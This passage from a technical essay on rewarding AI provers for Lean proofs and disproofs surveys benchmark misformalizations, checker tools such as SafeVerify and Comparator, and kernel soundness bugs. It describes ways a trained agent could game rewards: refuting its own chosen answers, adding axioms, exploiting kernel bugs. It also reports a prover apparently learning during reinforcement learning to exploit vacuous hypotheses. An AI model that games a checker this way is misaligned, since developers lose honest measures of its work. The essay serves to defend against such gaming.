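    ¬ ∃ m : ℕ, IsGreatest {p : ℕ | Nat.Prime p} m := by sorry
```

An agent should earn a reward for impossibility only by proving a statement like `no_largest_prime`, which rules out every candidate. A disproof of one candidate is still useful, since it may expose a wrong answer key. But rewarding the agent for refuting a candidate it chose itself would be a serious mistake, because it could answer 0 to every such problem and prove that 0 is wrong.

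*Formal Conjectures* separates finding an answer from proving it correct. For a question like "what is the smallest *n* such that P(*n*)?", the solver has to replace a placeholder with a value and then prove that the value is right. A solver could give a useless answer by defining the value as "the smallest *n* such that P(*n*)".

The same trick works on yes-or-no questions. Reservoir's *Comparator*, the documentation of a proof-checking tool in Lean's package index, gives an example in which the solver must supply a proposition and prove it equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. The designer wants "true" or "false", but the solver can supply the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the equivalence trivial to prove. The documentation therefore requires an additional check, possibly by a human, for every challenge that leaves the solver a blank like this to fill.

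*Formal Conjectures* avoids the problem for yes-or-no questions by stating P directly, or "not P" once someone has resolved the question negatively. A reward program can similarly fix both F and "not F" in advance and let the agent prove either one. It shouldn't combine them into one target, "F or not F", because that statement is provable in Lean's standard logic for every F.

### What the checker has to enforce

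Even when the target is right, the reward program must check that the agent proved that target and that the proof is complete. The Lean Language Reference distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are written to mislead the user or exploit bugs. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. This is a sensible default for reinforcement learning, because training reinforces any trick that earns a reward.

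One requirement is that the statement be unaltered. Comparing the text is not enough, because an agent that can edit the surrounding file could redefine "prime" without changing the theorem's wording. In a May 2025 discussion on the Lean community's forum, Rute (2025) proposed a tool that would check that the declarations with the same name in a reference file and the submission have the same type, which in Lean means the same statement. The tool would also report which axioms each proof uses.

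Ideally, the reference statement is older than the disproof. *Formal Conjectures* describes how a formal proof confirmed a newly announced counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse. The proof was checked against a statement already in the collection, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit the counterexample.

The proof must also contain no `sorry`, including in the lemmas it relies on. Lean's editor shows blue double check marks beside a theorem even when one of those lemmas is unfinished. Lean treats `sorry` as an axiom, however, so the command `#print axioms` reveals it. For an ordinary complete proof that command should list at most three axioms:

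- `propext`, which makes logically equivalent propositions equal
- `Quot.sound`, which makes related objects equal when Lean groups them into classes
- `Classical.choice`, which picks an element from any nonempty type

Any other axiom is an extra assumption, and an agent that can add its own axioms can assume whatever it needs. A joke proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows why a checker should reject unfamiliar axioms. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in a function that extracts part of a string. For a one-byte piece at an extremely large position, the function's logical definition returned an empty string, but its compiled version returned the whole original string. The company's researchers used the two results to prove that an empty string equals a nonempty one. They derived Fermat's theorem from that contradiction, and Lean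 4.33.1 displayed its blue check marks for the proof.

The kernel was not at fault. Lean lets a proof rely on the output of compiled code only through an extra axiom, and the Fermat proof listed a fourth axiom. This axiom is named `Lean.trustCompiler` in the Lean manual, but in the Fermat proof it had a longer name generated for that theorem. A reward program that banned axioms by name could have missed it, but one that permitted only the standard three would have caught it. That restriction can also block correct disproofs, because checking a witness can take a long calculation, and without compiled code an agent may have a correct counterexample but no proof that the kernel can process in time.

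Two tools automate most of these checks. Reservoir's *SafeVerify* describes a script that compares a compiled submission with a compiled target file. The script checks that each declaration has the same name, kind and type, that completed definitions are unchanged, and that proofs use only the three standard axioms. It also rechecks the submission's declarations with the kernel. By default it does not recheck imported files, and it does not look for instructions that replace a function's logical definition with different compiled code.

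SafeVerify lets a submission change any definition that depends on `sorry`, because tasks often require filling in blanks. If the target is "the answer is not *v*" and *v* is a blank, an agent can fill it with an absurd value and prove the target. Comparator also allows blanks when the challenge lists them, so both tools would accept a proof that only refutes the agent's own answer.

Comparator is designed for untrusted submissions. It builds the submission in a sandbox, which limits what the code can do to the rest of the computer, and exports the result. It then confirms that every declaration used in the statement matches the trusted version, checks the axioms and runs the proof through the kernel. Users can add nanoda as a second checker. They must not compile the submission before running Comparator, because its code could alter the trusted file.

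Comparator succeeds only if the submission proves every theorem on the user's list. A developer who wants to accept either a proof or a disproof therefore needs separate runs, one for `task` and one for `task_false`. Listing both in the same run would require the agent to prove a contradiction.

### The Collatz "disproof"

*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the kernel bug behind the July 2026 "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture involved new data types that contain themselves inside another type, such as a tree whose branches form a list of trees. The kernel builds an auxiliary version of such a type. If the type had a parameter that its contents never used, the kernel dropped the parameter from the auxiliary version before checking it. Someone could hide an invalid expression there and use it to prove "False", and from that the negation of the conjecture.

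Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the bug, because the part of Lean that reads source files checks those parameters and rejects the invalid expression. The exploit used metaprogramming (code that generates other code) to send the declaration straight to the kernel. De Moura argues that the kernel must reject bad declarations wherever they come from. He calls suggestions to restrict metaprogramming misguided, since an attacker can also write compiled files directly.

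Running the kernel in a separate process protects against some attacks but would not have stopped the one that used the Collatz bug. That bug was in the kernel's rules for accepting declarations, and exporting the bad declaration did not fix it. A different bug, fixed a week earlier, could be exploited only by malicious code running in the same process as the kernel, so it did not affect Comparator, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026).

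The "disproof" also passed a week-old version of nanoda, which had a separate bug: it failed to verify a name in another part of the proof. The nanoda developers had already fixed this, so a current copy would have rejected the proof. A second checker is useful only to the extent that it has different bugs from the first, so Lean4Lean would not have helped. Its code for these data types was adapted from the official kernel and had the same bug.

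Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubts that independent checkers are worth the trouble. He knew of no case where one had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed, and he compares them to a spare car that you tow everywhere and that breaks down when the first one does. De Moura's postmortem, published two days later, offers some evidence against this view. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI system to find further mistakes in the kernel, and nanoda, an independent checker, caught all of them.

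Nanoda has since caught both known exploits of one Lean soundness bug but accepted a bogus proof that relied on another, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (August 2026). Running nanoda still seems worthwhile for a reward program because an agent then usually has to defeat two implementations, but false proofs remain possible.

None of this helps when the statement is wrong. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately misstated the Goldbach conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Instead of requiring the primes' sum to equal the even number, his version required the sum minus the number to be zero. Subtraction on Lean's natural numbers is truncated, meaning that results below zero become zero. Because 3 + 3 − 20 is therefore zero, 3 and 3 count as a pair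 for 20, and they satisfy his statement for every even number from 6 upward. Comparator Live, an online version of the tool, reported that all six of its kernel checks had accepted the proof.

The kernels correctly accepted Karazoupis's proof because the formal statement is true, so rerunning the proof on a better kernel would not change the result. Rerunning does help after a kernel bug is fixed, because a developer can discard any old disproofs that fail, although a model already trained on a bogus one may keep the behavior it learned. Trying the number 20 exposes the error in Karazoupis's case immediately, since 3 + 3 is 6.

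## Documented errors in miniF2F and other benchmarks

Karazoupis misstated the Goldbach conjecture on purpose, but the benchmarks for comparing AI provers contain many accidental errors. People have spent years correcting some of these benchmarks, and the corrections show how often a formal statement is false even though the original problem is fine, and how long such errors go uncorrected.

### miniF2F and its many copies

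Zheng, Han and Polu (2021) introduced miniF2F, the benchmark with the longest record of documented errors. Its 488 problems come from two American high-school contests (the AMC and AIME), the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and high-school and undergraduate courses. Developers use half of the problems for validation while building a model and the other half for the final test.

The original statements used Lean 3, an older version of the language. Several groups converted them to Lean 4 and corrected errors, each in its own copy. Kaiyu Yang maintains one widely used copy, and the company Harmonic made a cleaner one. According to Rute (2025), in *ProverBench*, a discussion on the Lean community's forum, few researchers adopted Harmonic's copy because it also changed which problems belong to the test half. Ammanamanchi and colleagues add that researchers often don't specify in their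 papers which copy they used, which makes their scores hard to compare.

In April 2025 the team behind the Kimina prover released another copy of miniF2F. Junqi Liu, a member of the team, wrote that they had fixed five wrong problems, in a forum discussion of the new model opened by his colleague Baksys (*Kimina Prover Preview*, 2025). Ospanov and colleagues also report five and explain that the errors had made the theorems unprovable.

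The team missed at least one other fault.

```lean
theorem mathd_algebra_275 (x : ℝ)
    (h : ((11 : ℝ) ^ (1 / 4)) ^ (3 * x - 3) = 1 / 5) :
    ((11 : ℝ) ^ (1 / 4)) ^ (6 * x + 2) = 121 / 25 := by sorry
```

The problem is about the fourth root of 11, but Lean evaluates the exponent 1 / 4 as natural-number division, which gives 0. Since 11 to the power 0 is 1, and every power of 1 is 1, the hypothesis reduces to 1 = 1/5, which makes the statement vacuous. In the discussion that Rute started, Thomas Zhu pointed out that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had "solved" the problem by deriving a contradiction from the hypothesis, while Kimina's prover had not found the contradiction. He suspected that DeepSeek's model had learned to exploit such errors during reinforcement learning. Harmonic's copy already had the right exponent, and the Kimina team accepted Zhu's correction the same day.

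With the correct negation, an agent could earn an undeserved reward for proving this statement but not for disproving it.

Google DeepMind evaluates AlphaProof on its own copy of miniF2F. According to the copy's page in Lean's package index, *MiniF2F*, the maintainers removed all known false statements and strengthened many others to match the English. They also attached an English description to each problem, taken from their best estimate of its source, so that readers can spot misformalizations more easily. This seems sensible, because readers can't tell from the Lean statement alone that the exponent above should be a quarter.

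### What the 2025 review found

Ospanov and colleagues published the most thorough review in November 2025. They compared the formal statements, the English versions and the original contest problems by hand. The formal and English versions did not match for more than half of the 488 problems, and the reviewers changed over 300 Lean statements.

They sorted the most important faults into three groups.

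| Fault in the Lean statement | Test (244) | Validation (244) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified | 40 | 48 | 88 |
| Excessively simplified | 45 | 36 | 81 |
| Unprovable | 13 | 3 | 16 |

These add up to 185 problems, or 38%, which fits the paper's estimate that about 40% of the formal statements contained an error. The rest of the 300 changes presumably include correct statements that the reviewers rewrote to resemble the contest more closely.

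For a reward based on proofs, the 169 simplified statements are the main problem. A 1983 IMO problem, for example, asks for a proof of an inequality about the sides of a triangle and for the cases where equality holds. The Lean version omitted the equality cases. Such omissions raised provers' scores. Goedel-V2, one of the stronger provers in the study, proved 42 of the 45 excessively simplified test problems before the repair and 36 after it. For the older DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, the number fell from 21 to 10.

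The 16 unprovable statements matter more for a reward based on disproofs. They make up 3.3% of miniF2F, close to the four in 100 that *Formal Conjectures* found in its own sample. Errors that make a problem easier are about ten times as common in miniF2F as errors that make it impossible.

It isn't always obvious which version of a statement is the faithful one. An AIME problem from 1990 asks for the positive solution of an equation with three fractions:

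1/(*x*² − 10*x* − 29) + 1/(*x*² − 10*x* − 45) − 2/(*x*² − 10*x* − 69) = 0.

The old Lean version assumed that none of the denominators is zero. Ospanov and colleagues removed this assumption, which they count as a simplification because the contest didn't state it. Joseph Myers, who writes formal versions of IMO problems, said in the discussion Rute started that he, by contrast, adds such an assumption whenever a hypothesis contains a division.

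Myers's convention is safer for disproofs because, without the assumption that the denominators are nonzero, a value of *x* that makes one of them zero could be a counterexample. That doesn't happen in this problem. If any one of the denominators is zero, the other two fractions don't cancel, so the only positive solution is still 13.

The review produced two corrected versions. In v2s ("s" for simplified), the English and Lean statements match, and both include the answer if the problem asks for one. In v2c ("c" for competition), the AMC and IMO problems are as hard as they were in the contest. The prover gets the multiple-choice options without being told which is correct, or must supply the answer itself if the contest offered no options.

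The multiple-choice format suits disproofs. An agent can refute a v2s statement that contains a wrong answer by refuting that answer alone, but to refute a v2c statement that lists five options, it has to rule out all five. Statements that leave a blank for the answer are riskier. In the 1983 triangle problem, the solver has to supply a condition on the sides and prove that equality holds exactly when the condition does. It could supply the equality itself as the condition, which would make the proof trivial.

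### Two ways to score the same proofs

Ospanov and colleagues also tested complete pipelines, in which one model translates the English problem into Lean and a second model tries to prove the translated statement. They allowed up to 128 translations and 32 proof attempts per problem, and scored the results under two rules. The "full score" rule counts any proof that Lean accepts. The "Olympiad" rule gives no credit if the translation made the problem excessively simple, since a contest jury would give little or no credit for solving an easier problem.

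These results on the test half are for the team's best pair, the Kimina autoformalizer and the Goedel-V2-7B prover. The original benchmark is v1.

| Version | Full score | Olympiad rule |
|---|---|---|
| v1 | 77.5% | 49.2% |
| v2s | 74.2% | 69.7% |
| v2c | 65.6% | 61.5% |

On v1, the two rules differ by 69 of the 244 problems. In all 69, Lean accepted a proof of something much easier than the contest problem. On v2s, the difference is 11 problems.

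Part of that improvement probably comes from changing the questions. If the English text asks for a value without giving it, a translator that works out the answer and puts it into the Lean statement makes the prover's job easier, and the translation can lose credit under the Olympiad rule. In v2s the English text already contains the answer, so the same translation is faithful. The pair also did better on v2c than on v1, even though v2c doesn't include the answers, so clearer and more accurate problem texts seem to help too.

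The paper's headline figures come from several different settings, which are easy to mix up.

| Figure | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| 97% | Translations by the model Herald on v1, as scored by an automated judge |
| 66% | Herald's translations on v1, as scored by people, averaged over both halves |
| 69% | Published accuracy of provers that start from the v1 Lean statements |
| 36% | A complete pipeline on v1 under the Olympiad rule |
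| 40% | Apparently the Kimina autoformalizer with DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B on the v1 test half, Olympiad rule (40.2%) |
| 70% | The Kimina autoformalizer with Goedel-V2-7B on the v2s test half, Olympiad rule (69.7%) |

The abstract presents the last two as an improvement from 40% to 70%, but they seem to belong to different provers. With Goedel-V2-7B in both cases, the improvement is from 49.2% to 69.7%, which is still large.

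### Human and automated judges

The gap between 97% and 66% concerns whether a translation is faithful, which is the central question for any reward for disproofs. The automated judge uses one model to translate the Lean statement back into English and another to compare that English with the original problem. Ospanov and colleagues also had Lean experts check the translations. The table shows the share of v1 test problems for which each judge accepted the translation.

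| Translator | Translations allowed | Automated judge | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herald | 1 | 49.6% | 55.3% |
| Herald | 128 | 97.5% | 62.7% |
| Kimina | 1 | 58.6% | 88.1% |
| Kimina | 128 | 98.4% | 90.6% |

With 128 translations per problem, the automated judge approved nearly everything, although the experts rejected more than a third of Herald's translations. With a single translation, the judge was stricter than the experts, and much stricter for Kimina.

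The number of attempts is a more likely explanation. In the 128-translation setting, the experts looked only at the first translation that compiled, while the automated judge apparently had all of them to choose from. If the judge approved bad translations only 3% of the time and its mistakes were independent, the chance that it would approve at least one of 128 bad translations would be 1 − 0.97¹²⁸, or about 98%. Ospanov and colleagues similarly suggest that more samples give the judge more chances to hallucinate. The two results are therefore not quite comparable, but the danger is realistic, because a developer who generates translations until a judge approves one is partly selecting for the judge's mistakes.

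### A cube root that Lean can refute

One of the 16 unprovable statements formalizes an English problem that asks for a proof that *r*³ + 1/*r*³ = 5778 if *r* is a real number and ∛*r* + 1/∛*r* = 3. The English claim is true. If *c* = ∛*r*, then *c* + 1/*c* = 3, so *r* + 1/*r* = 3³ − 3 × 3 = 18, and *r*³ + 1/*r*³ = 18³ − 3 × 18 = 5778.

```lean
theorem algebra_5778 (r : ℝ)
    (h₀ : r ^ (1 / 3 : ℝ) + 1 / r ^ (1 / 3 : ℝ) = 3) :
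    r ^ 3 + 1 / r ^ 3 = 5778 := by sorry
```

This time the exponent does equal 1/3, but Mathlib's definition of a negative number raised to that power differs from the one taught at school, where the cube root of −8 is −2. To be consistent with complex powers, Mathlib defines a negative *r* to the power 1/3 as the cube root of |*r*| multiplied by the cosine of 60 degrees, which is 1/2. For −8 the result is therefore 1.

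This lets a negative number satisfy the hypothesis. If *t* is the cube root of |*r*|, the hypothesis becomes *t*/2 + 2/*t* = 3, or *t*² − 6*t* + 4 = 0. One solution is *t* = 3 + √5, which gives *r* = −(3 + √5)³, or about −143.6. Then *r*³ + 1/*r*³ is about −3 million, not 5778.

Ospanov and colleagues wrote a formal disproof using a negative *r*. An agent that submitted the same disproof for a reward would have found a real property of Mathlib's power function, but the contest problem would still be solvable. The reviewers fixed the statement by defining a root function that agrees with the school definition, and the Kimina prover then proved it. Assuming that *r* is not negative would also have fixed the statement.

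Provers could also prove some of the other repaired statements. Of the 13 in the test half, Goedel-V2 proved eight, and the other four provers in the study proved four or five each. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran a similar experiment on 20 faulty problems from four datasets. Two provers solved none of them as written. After the repair, one solved three and the other solved two.

### ProofNet, PutnamBench and the rest

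miniF2F is not unusually bad. ProofNet is a set of 371 exercises from undergraduate textbooks, and *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) reports mistakes in 118 of them, or 32%. The correctors went through the benchmark three times. Each time they read all the statements, ran a prover and looked for proofs that exploited a flaw, and used automatic tools to search for counterexamples and contradictory hypotheses. The result is a corrected version called ProofNet#.

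PutnamBench, a collection of problems from the undergraduate Putnam competition, has errors too. *Maestro* (2026), a paper on a prover of that name, reports machine-checked disproofs of 22 benchmark statements, including two in PutnamBench. One of these two formalizes a 2017 problem about a power series *f* whose coefficients are all 0 or 1. The task is to prove that *f*(1/2) is irrational if *f*(2/3) = 3/2.

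```lean
f (2/3) = 3/2 → Irrational (f 1/2)     -- before
f (2/3) = 3/2 → Irrational (f (1/2))   -- after
```

Lean parses `f 1/2` as *f*(1) divided by 2. A finite sum of powers of 2/3 has an odd denominator and can't equal 3/2, so infinitely many of the coefficients must be 1. At *x* = 1 the series then adds up infinitely many ones, and Lean gives such a divergent sum the value 0. Half of 0 is rational, so any series that satisfies the hypothesis is a counterexample to the faulty statement.

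The other 20 disproofs were of statements in four more benchmarks. According to *Maestro*, most of the 22 involved errors in the formalization, but one statement was already wrong in the research paper it came from.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues provide the broadest comparison. They ran automatic checkers on 13 versions of five benchmarks and counted the faults that Lean could certify, where a statement was unprovable, vacuous or dependent on an added axiom. These are some of their results.

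| Version | Problems | Certified faults | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F, Yang's early Lean 4 copy | 488 | 13 | 5 |
| miniF2F, Yang's current copy | 488 | 6 | 0 |
| miniF2F, Harmonic | 485 | 0 | 0 |
| miniF2F, Kimina team (test half) | 244 | 1 | 0 |
| miniF2F-v2s | 488 | 8 | 3 |
| miniF2F-v2c | 488 | 8 | 3 |
| ProofNet | 371 | 5 | 5 |
| ProofNet# | 371 | 1 | 1 |
| FormalMATH | 5,560 | 141 | 55 |
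| ProverBench | 325 | 208 | 5 |

The last column matters most for disproofs, and it is surely an undercount. The checker tries values from small ranges, such as the integers from −10 to 10, so it is unlikely to find a witness like −(3 + √5)³. In ProofNet it found five counterexamples, while human correctors found 118 mistakes of all kinds. A strong prover would probably refute more statements than the checker did, though many of the 118 mistakes may have made the exercises easier rather than false.

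The counterexamples in v2s and v2c conflict with Ospanov and colleagues' report that they proved every statement in both versions, since no statement can be both proved and refuted unless Lean is inconsistent. The two teams may have examined different releases of the files, or the checker may have interpreted some statements incorrectly. Until this is resolved, it would be unwise to treat v2 as free of errors.

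Most of ProverBench's certified faults are axioms added in the benchmark's own files, some of them contradictory, but it also contains ordinary misformalizations. One problem asks for a proof that 4*kxy* − 1 never divides *x*^*m* + *y*^*n* when all the variables are positive integers. The Lean version used *z* to name the sum inside a hypothesis, then used *z* again in the conclusion, where it no longer had that meaning. By default Lean treats an undeclared name like this as a new variable, so the statement became that 4*kxy* − 1 divides no positive integer at all. In the discussion that Rute started, Niels Voss refuted it by setting *z* to 3 and everything else to 1, since 3 divides 3. He found errors in each of the first three problems he looked at.

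### Why a disproof here nearly always exposes a bad statement

Contest problems and textbook exercises have known solutions, so if an agent submits a valid disproof of a miniF2F statement, the formal statement is almost certainly wrong and the intended problem is still solvable. The main exceptions are problems whose English text or answer is wrong. Rute noticed that a ProverBench problem about polynomials is false in English as well. Even a disproof of such a problem only reveals an error in the text and doesn't show a limit on what mathematicians can do.

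This makes a disproof on miniF2F very poor evidence of impossibility, but very useful for maintaining the benchmark. In the discussion that Baksys opened, Jason Rute suggested running a prover on the negation of every problem to find the errors.

The original miniF2F test set has 244 statements, 13 of which are unprovable. If only proofs count, the highest possible score is 231, or 94.7%. If disproofs also count, a prover can score 100% by proving those 231 and refuting the other 13. The extra 5.3 points all come from false impossibility verdicts if the disproofs are read as verdicts on the contest problems.

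These items matter more as provers improve. Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, lists a best score of 99.6% on the test half, or 243 of 244 problems. That score must come from a corrected version, since the original has too many unprovable statements to allow it. On the original, a prover that strong would solve nearly every solvable problem, so nearly all the problems left would be faulty.

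These errors matter more because developers frequently reuse the validation half of miniF2F for training, as Ospanov and colleagues note. Three of the 16 unprovable statements are in that half. With a reward for disproofs, a model that already proves the other 241 every time could earn more reward only on those three.

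## How often automatic translation is unfaithful

People can correct miniF2F's 488 problems by hand, but not a training set as large as AlphaProof's, which has 80 million formal statements. Developers therefore use other programs to check the translator's output. An agent can earn a reward for refuting any false statement that passes those checks.

### From an English problem to a training task

Pipelines vary, but usually a model samples several Lean translations of a problem, and the developer discards those that don't compile. The developer can also send Lean's error messages back to the model for another attempt. A second model compares each translation that compiles with the English, either directly or after translating the Lean back into English, and the developer keeps those that score well.

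| Step | What it catches | What gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling several translations | Occasional slips, if another sample is right | Mistakes the model makes every time |
| Compiling | Bad syntax, unknown names, mismatched types | Any well-formed statement of the wrong problem |
| Translating back into English | Dropped conditions, changed numbers | Symbols that mean something unusual in Lean |
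| Asking a model to judge | Many visible differences in meaning | Errors that the judge misreads as the translator did |
| Repairing from error messages | Whatever stops the statement from compiling | Changes of meaning, including new ones from the repair |

Translating a formal statement back into ordinary language is a weak check for errors caused by Lean's odd conventions. If *n* ^ (3/2) uses natural-number division, Lean computes the exponent as 1, but a model will probably translate the expression back as "*n* to the power 3/2", which matches the original.

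Compiling is the only step that gives a certain answer, and it doesn't show whether a translation keeps the original meaning. Programmers can test code by running it, but *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) explains that checking a translation's meaning requires comparing an English sentence, which relies on unstated conventions, with an exactly defined formal expression. Developers therefore rely heavily on model judges. According to *SemantEq* (2026), some also train the translator on a judge's verdicts, which could teach it errors that the judge overlooks.

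### Compile rates on textbook mathematics

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had eight systems translate 227 statements from four university textbooks on algebra, topology, and real and complex analysis. They accepted a translation if it compiled and two judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. They then added two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, with GPT-5.2 as the only judge. These are some of the results.

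| Translator | Compiled | Accepted | Errors found among compiled translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina autoformalizer | 33.6% | 12.4% | 60% |
| Herald | 21.6% | 10.1% | 47% |
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% | 9% |
| GPT-5.2 agent with tools | 87.2% | 57.7% | 27% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3% | 83.3% | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0% | 83.3% | 1.4% |

The last column matters most for a reward because an agent only receives statements that compile. Its figures are lower bounds because they count only errors in translations that the judges had rejected. People identified the agent's errors, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol identified those of the other systems. In a test against human labels, this pair of models missed about one error in six. Zhang and colleagues estimate that 30% of the agent's compiled translations were unfaithful once errors that the judges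 accepted are included.

The agent compiled almost four times as many statements as GPT-5.2 did in one attempt, but a larger share of them were wrong. Much of this came from repairing translations that had failed to compile. With only the tool that returns Lean's error messages, GPT-5.2's compiled translations rose from 54 to 203 and its accepted ones from 45 to 127, but those that compiled and failed the judges also rose, from 9 to 76. A model can clear an error by dropping or changing the condition that caused it.

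Long repair attempts are a warning sign. With error messages available, the judges accepted 82.9% of the results from runs of one or two steps, but 11.5% of those from runs of 19 to 24 steps. (Some of the long runs presumably never compiled at all.)

Several of the errors turned true exercises into false statements. One exercise asks for a proof that a nonempty set of real *n* × *n* matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The exercise implicitly assumes that the matrices are invertible, but Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore satisfies the hypotheses in Lean but does not contain the identity. GPT-5.2 gave this translation 6 out of 10, while Gemini and one of the three human reviewers gave it 10.

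In another exercise, a complex function *g* has a logarithm on a region if *g* is never zero there and sends every loop in the region to a loop that can shrink to a point without crossing zero. The agent's translation of the second condition never uses the loop and is always true, so the Lean statement implies that every analytic *g* without zeros has a logarithm. The function *g*(*z*) = *z* on the plane with zero removed is a counterexample, so an agent could refute the statement although the exercise is correct.

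Opus 5.5 made a similar error with the formula for the number of abelian groups of size *n*. Its translation made that number 1 for every *n*, but the formula gives 2 for *n* = 4. People miss such errors too. Most reviewers accepted a translation that dropped the hypothesis *a* ≤ *b*, and Lean confirmed that the resulting statement is false when *b* < *a*.

### What a judge's verdict is worth

To test their judges, Zhang and colleagues had three people independently score 59 translations by Harmonic's system Aristotle. The judges agreed with the human majority on 54. The judges accepted 46 translations, and the human majority considered 44 of those faithful. Their rejections were less reliable, as the human majority agreed with only 10 of 13.

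The value of a verdict also depends on how often the translator is wrong. Suppose that a share *e* of the compiled translations is unfaithful, and that the judge accepts a share *m* of the unfaithful ones and rejects a share *f* of the faithful ones. The share of rejections that are real errors is then

*e*(1 − *m*) / (*e*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *e*)*f*).

If *m* and *f* are both 10%, the share of rejected translations that are actually wrong is 79% for a translator that is wrong 30% of the time, but only 8% for one that is wrong 1% of the time. That would explain the results for the two newest models. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 of their compiled translations, and the reviewing models found errors in only four. In nine cases GPT-5.2 accepted one model's translation and rejected the other's, although Lean could prove the two equivalent.

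Wrongly rejecting translations loses a developer training data but doesn't cause false impossibility verdicts. The risk of such verdicts depends on the share of accepted translations that are unfaithful, which is *em* / (*em* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*)). With the same judge, this share is about 4.5% for the weaker translator and 0.1% for the stronger one, so a better translator seems to help a lot even if the judge doesn't improve. But these figures are for textbook exercises, and the newest models may have seen the textbooks in training.

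### Harder problems, and the direction of the errors

Automatic translation is unfaithful much more often in postgraduate and research mathematics. *ShadowBench* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests systems on 178 problems from eight areas, asking for both a formal statement and its proof. For each problem, experts had already prepared a reference statement and a set of its consequences, called "shadows", that together imply it.

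The evaluation runs two checks in Lean. The forward check tests whether the system's statement implies every shadow, which is the implication a proof needs. The backward check tests whether the shadows together imply the system's statement, which is the implication a disproof needs.

The best system was Claude Code running Opus 4.8 with added Lean tools. Its translations compiled for 110 of the 178 problems (61.8%), but only 20 (11.2%) passed both checks. The added tools raised the compile rate by 41.6 percentage points and the share passing both checks by 8.4 points.

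| Result of the checks | Translations | Would a proof settle the problem? | Would a disproof refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed both | 20 | Yes | Yes |
| Passed only the backward check (too weak) | 20 | Not shown | Yes |
| Passed only the forward check (too strong) | 5 | Yes | Not shown |
| Passed neither | 65 | Not shown | Not shown |

Among the errors with a clear direction, statements that were too weak outnumbered those that were too strong by four to one. The benchmark's design partly explains this ratio, which makes it less reassuring for a reward for disproofs. Each system had to prove its own statement, and a false statement has no proof, so translations that would cause false impossibility verdicts should never have reached the 110. A pipeline that writes only statements and leaves the proofs to someone else has no such filter, so its share of overly strong statements is probably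 higher.

The 65 translations that passed neither check are also hard to interpret. A check fails when a prepared proof doesn't work, sometimes only because the system named a definition differently.

In a public contest on an early version of the benchmark, many low-scoring entries replaced the target with a trivial statement. A proof of such a statement could earn an undeserved reward, but nobody could refute the statement.

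Han and colleagues also tested model judges on 242 compiled translations from six systems. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 each voted three times on every translation, and the majority decided. Two mathematicians judged the same translations and considered 17.8% of them faithful. Of the translations that the models approved, 23.5% were faithful, so the models' approval was weak evidence of faithfulness. The models also recognized only 9.3% of the faithful translations. The published rates correspond to 17 approvals, four of them correct.

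That is far below the 96% in Zhang and colleagues' test. The difficulty of the problems seems to be the main reason. The same panel did much better on a small Llama model's translations of ProofNet's undergraduate exercises. Of the translations it approved, 86.5% were faithful. But 80% of all the model's translations were faithful, so the panel's approval didn't add much there either. ProofNet's statements are shorter and mostly have a single conclusion, while a ShadowBench solution needs 4.5 auxiliary declarations on average.

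### Errors in definitions and context

A statement can look right but rely on a faulty definition elsewhere. In *MechAlign*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 201 main results from 173 of OpenAI's mathematics projects, each accompanying a research manuscript. Their tool starts from the main theorem and collects every definition in the project that affects its meaning. The review is preliminary and gives no error rate, but it describes one case in detail.

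The manuscript claims that there is a finite two-dimensional complex, a shape built from points, edges and triangles, with certain properties. The Lean theorem consists of a name and a reference to a definition called `MainStatement`, so someone who reads only the theorem learns nothing about dimension. Its meaning depends on 24 of the 4,550 declarations in the files it draws on, and none of the 24 requires the complex to be two-dimensional. OpenAI discloses this in its notes, but a model with access to the whole project reported that the theorem matched the claim.

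The omission makes the statement too weak, so the proof leaves out part of what the manuscript claims.

Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, measured how well models handle such context. They supplied the relevant definitions and conventions for both sides of 460 pairs of informal and formal statements. Four experts linked each phrase to its counterpart and marked the links as faithful or not. Of the 460 formal statements, 296 were unfaithful. Eight models then attempted the same task.

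GPT-6 Astra did best. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on faithful and unfaithful statements) was 93.1% when marking any part of a statement as wrong counted as judging the statement unfaithful. But it found every defect in only 34.3% of the unfaithful statements, and in 4.5% of those with two or more defects. It never connected the relevant passages for 68.6% of the defects that involved surrounding context.

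If the developer discards unfaithful statements, finding one defect in a statement is enough. Repair is riskier, because fixing one defect may leave another. Sorting errors by direction is also unsafe when a judge may miss some of a statement's defects. For example, the judge might report an extra hypothesis but miss a dropped condition that makes the statement refutable.

### Why judges miss errors

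A judge is usually the same kind of model as the translator and tends to misread the same things. Both may take the inverse of a matrix in Lean to be the ordinary inverse. Adding judges helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Kohli used a standard formula for the number of independent votes that *k* judges are worth:

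*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*),

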